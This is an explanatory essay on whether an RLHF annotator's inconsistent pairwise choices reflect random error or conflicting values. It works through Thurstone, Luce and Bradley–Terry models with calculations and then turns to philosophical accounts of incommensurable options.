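# Inconsistent choices by one person: random error or value conflict in random utility models

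## What happens when an annotator answers the same comparison two ways?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on the judgments of annotators, people who compare two replies and pick the better one. An annotator who sees the same two replies again on another day sometimes picks the other one. The mathematics behind this training goes back to Thurstone, Luce, and Bradley and Terry, and most people who use it treat such a reversal as random error around a stable preference. The annotator may instead be torn between two values and have never worked out how much of one to give up for the other.

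Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks a medical assistant how bad the outlook is. The assistant could reply frankly that a cure is very unlikely and give the typical survival time in months. Or it could reply gently that the illness is serious, that its course varies a good deal from person to person, and that the oncologist can go through the figures whenever the patient wants them. Both replies are accurate. An annotator compares the two replies ten times over several weeks, always among many other pairs, and picks the frank one six times and the gentle one four times.

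### From a comparison to a score

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two options is better or preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the annotator reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies to the last message, and marks a preference. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale, with "much better" for either reply at the ends and a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so no tie. Developers often keep only which reply won when they prepare the data for training. A comparison that allows no answer such as "equal" or "I cannot decide" is a forced choice. The prognosis annotator faced a forced choice ten times.

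The judgment is relative. Lambert points out that the winning reply may still be wrong or badly written, as long as the annotator prefers it to the alternative. Comparisons are still popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and because nobody knows how to express what people want from an assistant as an explicit formula.

A reward model learns from comparisons to give each output a single score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces one number. During training, the model scores both replies in a pair, and the training procedure adjusts it to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. The wider the gap, the higher the predicted probability that people will choose the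 higher-scoring reply. If the developers train the model on all ten answers about the prognosis, six push the frank reply's score up relative to the gentle one's and four push it down, which leaves a modest gap in favour of frankness.

The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotator is no longer involved at this stage, and their hesitation is reflected only in the scores.

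### Where people still do the comparing

AI models now do a large share of this labelling. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Academic experiments find that AI labels perform comparably, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If "noise" is meant to include reversals like those in the prognosis record, using the word presupposes that they are random error rather than value conflict.

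Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name safety training, personalisation and evaluation as areas where human preferences remain central. On safety training, Anthropic mentions in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in 2026, crowd workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair used stored facts about them and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised reply 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. An AI judge with access to the same stored facts predicted their clearer preferences with 59.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a reward model trained on such judgments, so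 having facts about the users did not make up for lacking their judgments.

The best-known case in evaluation is Arena, a public site that ranks models by having visitors vote between two models' replies. In July 2026 it added automatic scores to show while human votes accumulate.

### One person or many

A six-to-four split could also come from ten annotators who each saw the prognosis pair once. Each might be consistent, with six always preferring frankness and four always preferring gentleness. The split would then reflect disagreement between people rather than within-person variability, in which the same person answers the same comparison differently on different occasions.

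A 6–4 split among ten annotators looks the same in a tally as a 6–4 split in one annotator's answers, but the two call for different responses. A developer could satisfy all ten annotators by giving six of them a frank assistant and four a gentle one, but can't divide a single annotator this way. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that the main difficulty across people is finding a fair rule for trading off their values against each other, while within a person it is learning how that person wants to make the trade-off. Most research on plural values in AI concerns the first problem.

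One reason is that ordinary datasets hide the second. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Labels cost a dollar or more each, so paying for an answer one apparently already has probably looks wasteful. For their study, they had to find two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which they could match similar items rated by the same annotator. In a dataset without repeats, the prognosis annotator gives only one answer, "frank" or "gentle", and it looks as firm as every other answer.

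Researchers have to plan repeat comparisons if they want to see this variation. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged some of their pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, and the researchers kept these repeats out of the training data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, which analysed the answers of 404 people over three to five sessions. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the left and right positions and the order of the patients' features so that people would not recognise them.

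### Four ways to reach six out of ten

The most ordinary explanation is that the annotator preferred the frank reply all along and slipped four times by misreading, getting tired, or clicking the wrong button. Such slips certainly happen. In PRISM, where people score replies out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message. They suspect that the annotator had not read the reply carefully when giving it 47. But slips are unlikely to explain the whole prognosis record, because an annotator who made mistakes four times in ten would hardly be reading the replies.

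An annotator may also answer the same comparison two ways because the replies are nearly tied. Both seem good, the frank one perhaps slightly better, and something trivial decides the choice each time, such as a turn of phrase or which reply was on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks one option in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference of measurable strength, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to distinguish this from having no preference at all. Another PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see how those scores could reflect a changing opinion about greetings.

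A real change of mind could produce the same total. An annotator might answer "gentle" four times, watch a relative struggle to get a straight answer from a doctor, and then answer "frank" six times. Each answer was right for the annotator at the time, but a count of six to four leaves out the order, which is the only evidence of the change. Even the order can mislead. Keswani and colleagues saw some participants rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, and could not tell whether these people had thought the matter through or were getting tired and cutting corners. Developers would want to follow a change that came from thought and ignore one that came from fatigue.

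The last possible explanation is a conflict of values. The annotator sincerely believes both that patients are entitled to the truth about their lives and that one should not frighten a sick person more than necessary. Whether they choose the frank reply depends on which belief is more vivid that day. A similar conflict may explain another PRISM case, in which one annotator gave an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. They class this as a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. That category is broader than value conflict, because a salient consideration can be as shallow as the wording of a question.

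Nothing prevents one annotator from supplying all four causes in the course of ten answers.

### Indifference and conflict

Of these causes, the near-tie and the value conflict are the easiest to confuse, because in both the person can find no decisive reason to pick either option. Flanigan and Si separate them with two versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody must decide what a runaway trolley will hit. The choice is between a plastic bag and an old sandwich in one version, and between one's mother and 1,000 strangers in the other.

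Few people would have a settled answer to the first question, and few would mind, because nothing they care about is at stake. They are indifferent, meaning that the two options are equally good for them and any small improvement to one would settle the choice. In the second version, the person has strong reasons to save either the mother or the strangers, because they want both to protect their family and to save as many people as possible. They may find no authoritative way to weigh these aims against each other. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good either.

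Flanigan and Si capture this distinction by tallying the reasons for each option separately. Both tallies are close to zero for the bag and the sandwich, while both are high and similar in size for the mother and the strangers. The difference between the tallies is near zero in both cases. Standard choice models keep only this difference, so they can't tell the two cases apart, and indecision, as Flanigan and Si put it, "collapses to noise between decisive responses".

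A forced choice makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because both people must name a winner and either may do so arbitrarily. An "about the same" button would help only one of them. Someone choosing between the bag and the sandwich could press it honestly, but it would be an odd answer to a choice about one's mother. The prognosis annotator may be in either position, because someone who thinks both replies are fine and someone who is deeply torn between them can give the same ten answers.

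### Two readings of the record

If the inconsistency is random error, the annotator has a stable preference between the two replies but sometimes departs from it at random. Choosing the frank reply six times in ten then indicates a slight preference for it, and the four choices of the gentle reply show only how slight that preference is, and nothing else about the annotator's values.

On the conflict reading, the annotator holds values that favour different replies and has not reconciled them. The six frank choices and the four gentle ones then each express something the annotator cares about, and the annotator may have no settled preference that either set departs from.

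Slips and near-ties fit the random-error reading. A change of mind fits neither random error nor value conflict very well, because the annotator had a clear preference each time, just not the same one. Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions of choices from each participant and still found it difficult to establish why a person's answers had changed. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

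## How do Thurstone, Luce and Bradley–Terry turn inconsistency into random error?

Psychologists measured preferences from inconsistent answers long before reward models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as weights, shades of grey or handwriting specimens, and does not always give the same answer. Thurstone reasoned that because the answers fluctuate, the observer's impression of each thing must fluctuate too. He called this impression a "discriminal process", a term that left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

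Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959 reached nearly the same predictions as Thurstone from different starting points. Bradley and Terry wanted to estimate the strengths of several items from a table of wins and losses, and their formula involves no psychology. Luce took the probability of each choice as basic and gave every option a fixed value, without assuming fluctuating impressions.

### Thurstone's law

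The same handwriting specimen may seem a little better or worse to an observer on different occasions. Its scale value, S, is the most common impression it gives. The standard deviation of the impressions around that value is its "discriminal dispersion", σ, or simply its spread. Ambiguous specimens have a larger spread than clear ones. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone gave the example of handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or in German script, which might stir up prejudices unrelated to the handwriting itself.

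Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the impressions follow a normal curve. He called it an artificial construct and denied that people read a mental ruler with normally distributed errors. The definition can still fail a test, because the distance between two specimens should be the same whichever third specimen the experimenter measures from. If it isn't, the normal curve was the wrong choice.

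The law itself takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the impressions of option 1 have mean S₁ and spread σ₁, those of option 2 have mean S₂ and spread σ₂, and r is the correlation between the two impressions on the same occasion. The difference between the impressions has mean S₁ − S₂. To find its variance, write d₁ and d₂ for the amounts by which the impressions depart from their means that day. Squaring d₁ − d₂ gives d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂, and the average of this over many occasions is

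σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂.

The observer picks option 1 whenever the difference is above zero. How often that happens depends on how many standard deviations the mean difference lies above zero:

P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ[(S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Experimenters start from the observed proportion and want the distance, so Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, wrote the law the other way round:

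S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion, now usually called the probit. If the observer picks option 1 seven times in ten, x₁₂ is 0.524.

Case V, the simplest version, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that all options have the same spread, which serves as the unit of measurement. The square root becomes √2, and the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142x₁₂. If a person chooses one option over the other seven times in ten, the two are 0.742 units apart.

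Thurstone meant the law to apply first to a single observer who judges each pair many times and may not answer "equal". The prognosis annotator, who makes ten forced choices, is such an observer. Choosing the frank option six times in ten gives an x₁₂ of 0.253 and a Case V distance of 0.358.

### What Case V removes

Thurstone set out five cases. Case I is the full law for one observer, Case II extends it to a group, and Cases III to V simplify it to make it practical to solve. If every pair has its own correlation, each new proportion adds an unknown, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Even with one correlation for the whole series, an experimenter needs at least five specimens, which yield ten proportions for nine unknowns. With many specimens, the arithmetic, then done by hand, was "almost prohibitive". Case III usually sets the correlation r to zero, Case IV assumes that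 the spreads are not very different, and Case V assumes that they are equal. Thurstone considered Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful in future.

The correlation r between the two impressions can greatly affect how often the observer picks the better option, even when the options themselves stay the same. Suppose two options are 0.5 apart, each with a spread of 1. If r is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.447. The gap is then 1.118 standard deviations, and the observer picks the better option 86.8% of the time. If r is 0, the variance is 2, the standard deviation is 1.414, and the observer picks the better option only 63.8% of the time. An analyst who saw the 86.8% and assumed Case V would estimate the gap at 1.58, more than three times its true size.

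Two comparisons the prognosis annotator might face show where such differences could come from. The first is between the frank reply and a copy of it with one clumsy sentence added. On a day when frankness matters a lot to the annotator, both versions look better than usual, and on other days both look worse. The correlation is therefore high, and the annotator will nearly always pick the version without the clumsy sentence, even though it is only slightly better. The second is between the frank reply and the gentle one. On a day when frankness matters a lot, the frank reply looks better than usual and the gentle one may look worse, so the correlation could well be negative.

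If both spreads are 1, six frank choices in ten imply a gap of 0.11 when r is 0.9, 0.36 when r is 0, and 0.49 when r is −0.9. We can't tell from the tally alone which gap is right.

Thurstone considered what might cause a correlation, r, between an observer's impressions of two handwriting specimens. A generous mood makes both look better, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a specimen that looks unusually fine makes the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and judged it safe to set r to zero for them. His argument deals with moods and contrast. Setting r to zero looks much less safe for an annotator whose standard moves between honesty and kindness from day to day.

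### Luce's choice axiom

Thurstone postulated an imaginary psychological process behind the behaviour, whereas Luce only constrained observable choice probabilities, as Yellott (1977) remarked in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

The constraint, Luce's choice axiom, concerns what happens when some options are no longer available. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. The probability of choosing option i from S must be

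P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S).

Suppose the prognosis annotator would choose the frank reply half the time, the gentle reply a third of the time, and a reply that only refers the patient to the oncologist a sixth of the time. If the third reply is removed, the probability of choosing the frank reply becomes 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 60%. The odds of choosing the frank reply over the gentle one remain three to two.

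*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that Luce based the axiom on the idea that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking one of those left. How they narrow the options may well affect the result of a complicated decision, but it shouldn't affect a simple one. In that case, the probability of narrowing the choice to a subset S, multiplied by the probability of then picking option i from S, should equal the probability of picking i directly from the whole set. Rearranging that equation gives the axiom.

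The ratio rule follows almost immediately. Give each option a value v equal to its probability of being the choice from the full set, multiplied by any positive constant. The constant appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels, so the probability of choosing an option from any set is its own v divided by the sum of the v's in that set. For a pair,

P(1 chosen over 2) = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂).

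The values are fixed and only the answer varies. An annotator with v = 3 for the frank reply and v = 2 for the gentle one picks the frank reply with probability 0.6 every time. The rule includes nothing that differs between days when the annotator picks the frank reply and days when they pick the gentle one.

Annotators often see only pairs, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that data from pairs alone can never violate the axiom, since a pair contains no smaller set to choose from. The product rule does restrict choices between pairs. It allows circular answers, but for any three options, the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a must be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. Equivalently, odds multiply. If the annotator prefers the frank reply to the gentle one at odds of 1.5 to 1, and the gentle one to the referral at 2 to 1, they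 must prefer the frank one to the referral at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

Case V, which adds probit values instead, gives almost the same answer. The sum is 0.253 + 0.431 = 0.684, which corresponds to 75.3%. An experimenter would need about twenty thousand answers to that one pair just to bring the standard error down to the difference between 75.0% and 75.3%.

Neither model can handle the clumsy copy of the frank reply. Suppose the annotator prefers the original to the copy 86.8% of the time, and the original to the gentle reply 60% of the time. The product rule then implies that they will choose the copy over the gentle reply only about 19% of the time. That seems wrong, because an annotator who wants frankness today will surely still want it with one clumsy sentence. Thurstone's full law can give a more sensible answer. If the original's average value is 0.5 above the copy's, with r =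 0.9, and 0.49 above the gentle reply's, with r = −0.9, then the copy and the gentle reply have almost the same average value and the annotator picks each about half the time. The small flaw slightly lowers the frank reply's value, and the annotator is still divided about frankness.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Bradley and Terry's formula is Luce's ratio rule for pairs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Paired comparison model*, they assumed that every item has a strength, with the strengths adding up to one, and that the probability of choosing an item from a pair is its strength divided by the pair's total strength. Hamilton and colleagues trace the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Bradley and Terry did not know of when they rediscovered the formula.

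Statisticians have applied the Bradley–Terry model to university rankings, journal citations, wine tasting, animal behaviour and college sports. In most of these uses, it would be odd to call the less frequent result an error. When a weak chess player beats a strong one, for example, the weak player really did win, and the result is not a mistake in recording the score.

To get the form that reward models use, let each option's score s be the natural logarithm of its strength v. Dividing the top and bottom of v₁ / (v₁ + v₂) by v₁ gives

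P(1 chosen over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))).

This is the logistic function, and it depends only on the score gap. Turned round, it becomes

s₁ − s₂ = ln[p / (1 − p)],

so that seven choices in ten give ln(7/3), or 0.847. The same record gave a probit value of 0.524 and a Case V distance of 0.742, because the three calculations use different units. The probit value takes the spread of the difference as 1, Case V takes it as 1.41, and the logistic curve has a standard deviation of about 1.81.

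| Record | Probit value | Case V gap | Logistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 in 10 | 0.253 | 0.358 | 0.405 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.524 | 0.742 | 0.847 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.282 | 1.812 | 2.197 |

A small gap can have more than one cause. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*, noted that when a taste panel fails to tell two products apart, the products may be alike or the judges may have a poor sense of taste. Some versions of the formula multiply the gap by β, the inverse temperature, which sets how sharply choices respond to the gap, but β and the gap can't be estimated separately from one judge's choices on a single pair.

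### How Gumbel errors give the same formula

Luce's rule has no fluctuating impressions, but one can add them without changing its predictions, a discovery Yellott credits to Holman and Marley. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed value plus a normally distributed random disturbance, and the option with the higher total is chosen. Replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, produces Luce's rule.

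If option 1 has score s₁ and a Gumbel disturbance, the probability that its total comes out at or below some level x is exp(−v₁e^(−x)), where v₁ is e^(s₁). Option 1 wins if its total lands at x while the total for option 2 lands below x. To get the overall probability, multiply the density of option 1 at x by the probability that option 2 is lower, and add up over all levels:

P(1 chosen over 2) = ∫ v₁e^(−x) exp(−v₁e^(−x)) exp(−v₂e^(−x)) dx.

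Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of v₁e^(−(v₁ + v₂)t) for t from zero to infinity. The integral equals v₁ / (v₁ + v₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Each option's disturbance is Gumbel, and the difference between the two disturbances is logistic.

Hamilton and colleagues report a suggestion by Thompson and Singh for why impressions might follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose many small stimuli produce an impression. If the overall impression is their average, it will be roughly normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest single stimulus, it will often be roughly Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. On this account, Thurstone's model would suit an annotator who weighs everything in a reply, and Bradley–Terry would suit one who reacts to whatever stands out most.

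Yellott justified the Gumbel distribution differently. Someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should presumably be just as likely to choose coffee when offered ten identical cups of each. Among models of Thurstone's kind with independent disturbances, only the Gumbel version keeps this probability the same for any number of cups of each.

Neither justification rests on observations of people's impressions, and pairwise comparisons cannot show which distribution the disturbances follow. Yellott proved that other distributions, some of them very odd, yield the same probabilities for pairs as the Gumbel distribution does. The Gumbel becomes the only distribution that fits Luce's rule when people also choose among three options. He also showed that if the disturbances may be correlated, even choices from larger sets leave their distribution undetermined, because anything that raises or lowers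 all the options together cancels out when a person compares them.

The logistic curve in a reward model is therefore compatible both with impressions that fluctuate and with fixed values combined with some randomness in the choice itself. Using the curve does not commit developers to either account, whatever they call the random part.

### What one contradictory label does

To estimate the scores, a statistician looks for the values that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Hamilton and colleagues give the quantity to maximise, the log-likelihood. For the prognosis record it is

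6 ln p + 4 ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability of the frank reply. A reward model uses the same expression, summed over a whole dataset. For each comparison, the training procedure takes the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one, puts the gap through the logistic function, and takes the logarithm. It then adjusts the network to make the total as high as it can.

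A label changes the scores more when it is less likely under the current scores. If p is the current probability of a "frank" label, then a "frank" label raises the frank reply's score in proportion to 1 − p, and a "gentle" label lowers it in proportion to p. The gentle reply's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose the annotator has given nine answers, six frank and three gentle. The best-fitting gap between the frank and gentle scores is ln 2, or 0.693, and p, the probability of a frank answer, is 0.667. If the tenth answer is "gentle", the gradient on each score has size 0.667. One training step of size 0.1 then lowers the frank score by 0.067 and raises the gentle score by 0.067, so the gap narrows by 0.133. If the tenth answer is "frank", the gradient is half as large and the gap widens by 0.067. After refitting to all ten answers, the gap is 0.405 if the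 tenth was "gentle", a change of 0.288, and 0.847 if it was "frank", a change of only 0.154.

This calculation does not depend on why the annotator said "gentle". A misclick changes the scores exactly as much as an answer reached after an hour of sincere deliberation.

The formula also gives an infinite estimate of the gap when the annotator is perfectly consistent. If the annotator answered "frank" nine times out of nine, a wider gap would always make the record more probable. If the tenth answer is "gentle", the best estimate falls to ln 9, or 2.197. Hamilton and colleagues therefore require that, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other at least once. In practice, limits on training keep a reward model's scores finite, and since one network scores every reply, labels on other comparisons also affect the gap. With the basic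 method, though, perfectly consistent labels give only the order of the replies, not how far apart they are.

The sampling error in a short record is separate from the inconsistency the model describes. If someone chooses the frank reply seven times out of ten, the estimated gap of 0.847 has a standard error of about 0.69, so the record is quite compatible with no preference between the replies.

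The likelihood depends only on how many times each option was chosen over the other, not on the order of the answers or who gave them. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) defines choice rules that explicitly allow the same number to stand for the share of a population that prefers one option or for the probability that one person picks it. Thurstone was more careful when he extended his law to groups. He thought it was safe to assume a normal curve for a group of judges only if prejudices about particular features of the specimens did not divide the group.

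### Noise in the answer and noise in the values

The prognosis annotator might know which reply they prefer and click on the wrong one, or might prefer different replies on different days. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call the first response noise and the second preference noise. Response noise arises after a person has valued the options, for instance through inattention or a mistake in calculation. Preference noise is variation in the valuations themselves, which change with the person's attitudes, moods and course of deliberation.

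Bhatia and Loomes show why the distinction matters with a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A person values x dollars at x to the power α, so they prefer the certain $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when it is above 1. Their α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, with an average of 0.9, so they prefer the certain $5 on 60% of occasions. When Bhatia and Loomes add ordinary logistic response noise, the person chooses the gamble 53% of the time.

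So most of the choices go against the preference the person usually has. This happens because slips are unlikely when α is at its highest and the gamble is ahead by about 3.0 units of value, but common when α is at its lowest and the $5 is ahead by only about 0.65. Similarly, an annotator could prefer the gentle reply slightly on most days and the frank one strongly on a few, yet choose the frank one six times out of ten. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give the frank reply the higher score. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the score should reflect how often the annotator prefers a reply or how strongly.

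Some evidence from choices between gambles suggests that people have both preference noise and response noise. When one gamble is worse in every respect, preference noise alone would never lead anyone to choose it, because no change in attitude makes it attractive. Response noise alone would lead people to choose it fairly often if it were only slightly worse. Bhatia and Loomes report that people do sometimes choose the worse gamble, but much less often than response noise alone predicts. Asking an annotator to choose between the original frank reply and its clumsy copy would be a similar test, and a high rate of choosing the copy would point to carelessness.

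Bhatia and Loomes (2016), in *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice*, observed that the great majority of studies model only response noise and leave out preference noise, which they attributed partly to the convenience of Luce's formula. In their 2017 simulations, they generated choices with both kinds of noise and then fitted a model with only response noise. The fitted model made simulated people who were risk-neutral appear risk-averse.

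Thurstone's account suggests preference noise, because impressions fluctuate, and Luce's suggests response noise, because values stay fixed, but the models' predictions don't divide this way. Bhatia and Loomes note that the logistic and probit formulas can both describe a choice in which the person compares fixed values and a random amount is added to the difference. Case V also fits that description, although Thurstone meant it as a model of changing impressions. Preference noise has a detectable effect on choices when the amount of variation depends on the options. For example, changes in α matter a good deal in a choice between a gamble and a certain sum, but not at all in a choice between $5 and $6. Thurstone's full law allows for this because the spreads and the correlation may differ from pair to pair, while Case V and the usual Bradley–Terry model do not.

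### What the random term stands for

Economists know Luce's rule as the logit model, and many of them give its random term another meaning. They divide a person's utility into a part that the analyst can explain from recorded facts and a random term that covers everything else that influenced the choice. A commuter who takes the bus on Monday and drives on Tuesday may have had a good reason both times, such as rain or a heavy bag. The choices are then random only to an analyst who doesn't know those reasons.

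Suppose the prognosis annotator kept a diary, and it shows that on five of the ten days they had been thinking about patients' right to know the truth. They chose the frank reply on all five of those days and on one of the others. With only the tally, the best an analyst can do is predict "frank" every time and be right six times in ten. With the diary, the analyst can be right nine times, missing only the frank reply on a day without such thoughts. The four gentle replies, which had looked like noise, all came on days without such thoughts, so something the annotator values now explains them. The diary might instead have shown that the annotator chose the gentle reply when tired. The economists' reading is neutral between value conflict and fatigue, and only removes the presumption that an unexplained answer is a mistake.

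Thurstone was inconsistent about whether to treat the spread of impressions as error. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he called it the "discriminal error" but warned readers not to confuse it with the customary error of observation, which is a departure from something one can measure independently, such as the true weight of a cylinder. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote that his law allows no objective criterion for whether a judgment is correct, and that its proportions are only proportions of similar judgments. Yet in the same paper he described the law as dealing with "the magnitudes of errors of judgment", as if judgments could be checked against a correct value. In the later collection *The Measurement of Value*, he described the spread as a stimulus's "subjective ambiguity or stability", which better fits the frank and gentle replies.

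"Error" is an interpretation that people add to the formulas. It is most natural when the random term has the same distribution for every pair, because a disturbance that doesn't depend on the options, such as a misclick, probably has little to do with the person's values. In Case V and the Bradley–Terry model, however, the analyst assumes this fixed distribution before seeing any answers. If an annotator hardly ever chooses the clumsy copy over the original but wavers between the gentle reply and either frank version, the assumption fails, and carelessness is a poor explanation of the wavering. Models that build each option's total from several separate values can let the amount of variation depend on the pair, but this adds unknowns to estimate, which is why Thurstone gave it up in 1927.

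## What does it mean to be torn between two options?

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who came to him for advice during the Second World War. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only comfort. He knew that whatever he did for his mother would help her, but only her. Fighting could serve a whole nation, but it might also come to nothing, because he could get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

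The student tried to decide by asking which feeling was stronger. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else, he would stay. Sartre objected that the only way to measure such a love is to see what the person does. The student could not consult the feeling beforehand to find out whether he should stay, because only staying would prove that he loved her enough. In Thurstone's model, by contrast, the impression already has its strength that day, and the choice follows from it.

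The student's choice was hard partly because he could not foresee what would happen. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Even then, the choice looks hard. On the conflict reading, the prognosis annotator is in a much milder version of the same position. The annotator can read both replies in full, but one is still more honest and the other kinder.

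### The small-improvement argument

A torn person and an indifferent person both prefer neither option, so you can't tell them apart by asking which they prefer. Philosophers distinguish them by making one option slightly better. If Flanigan and Si's plastic bag had a five-dollar note inside, anyone who had been indifferent between the bag and the old sandwich would now save the bag. But if Sartre's student were offered a slightly more useful posting with the Free French, he would still be torn between leaving and staying with his mother.

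For the prognosis, let A be the frank reply with a clumsy sentence in it, A+ the same reply without that sentence, and B the gentle reply. Suppose the annotator may answer "neither", and answers as follows:

- A or B? Neither.
- A+ or A? A+.
- A+ or B? Neither.

If A and B were equally good for the annotator, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so the annotator would have to prefer it to B, but they don't. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, they are incommensurable.

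The argument has a longer history in decision theory than in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Luce presented a version in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. A year later, Luce published the choice axiom, which gives every option a fixed value and does not allow for such cases. The philosopher Joseph Raz later made the argument famous with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Slightly improving the legal career does not make either career better than the other.

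The person has to notice the improvement. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) mentions an extra grain of sugar that makes a drink sweeter without anyone tasting it. Someone who doesn't prefer the sweetened drink may have missed the difference. An annotator can easily see the clumsy sentence when the two frank versions are side by side, but may overlook it when comparing the frank reply with an entirely different one.

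Chang also gives an abstract version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. In it, the salary of one of two very different careers rises dollar by dollar, from so low that the career is clearly worse than the other to so high that it is clearly better. It is hard to believe that any single dollar takes it from worse to better, so there must be some salary in between at which it is neither. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents less would make this career worse and fifty cents more would make it better. A single dollar would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts the starting assumption, so the careers are not equal either.

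### Why two values need not make a hard choice

Honesty and kindness may be incommensurable without every choice between them being hard, a distinction Chang (2013) draws in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Two values may lack a common unit, so that nobody can say how many points of kindness a point of honesty is worth. People can still rank options that involve them, just as they can put tasks in order of importance without measuring the importance.

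Whether a choice is hard depends on the options. A reply that lists every way the cancer may kill the patient is more candid than the frank reply and far less kind. The annotator will reject it at once, although honesty and kindness conflict here just as they do between the frank reply and the gentle one. Wang makes the same point with two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. One shopper is indifferent between them. Another shopper, for whom apples and oranges differ just as much, prefers neither bundle and remains undecided after a small improvement to one of them.

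A person with ten irreducible values and a firm view of every trade-off between them would have a complete ranking of their options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, having many values does not by itself entail incommensurability. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and infers that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. To support that conclusion, Spizzirri would also have to show that people lack settled trade-offs, and for which options.

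The question also has to specify what the options should be better at. An annotator asked only which reply is more honest picks the frank one without being torn, but has difficulty when asked which is better overall.

### Perhaps one reply is better and the annotator cannot tell

On the epistemic view, the frank reply is better, or the gentle one is, or they are exactly equal, and the annotator doesn't know which. The best argument for this view is that people are worst at comparing options that differ greatly, and the small-improvement argument is most persuasive for those same options. An annotator who can't tell whether A beats B often can't tell whether A+ does either, so their "neither" would mean that they don't know which is better. Of the accounts of hard choices, this one fits the error reading best, since it assumes a definite ranking that a person's answers might reveal imperfectly.

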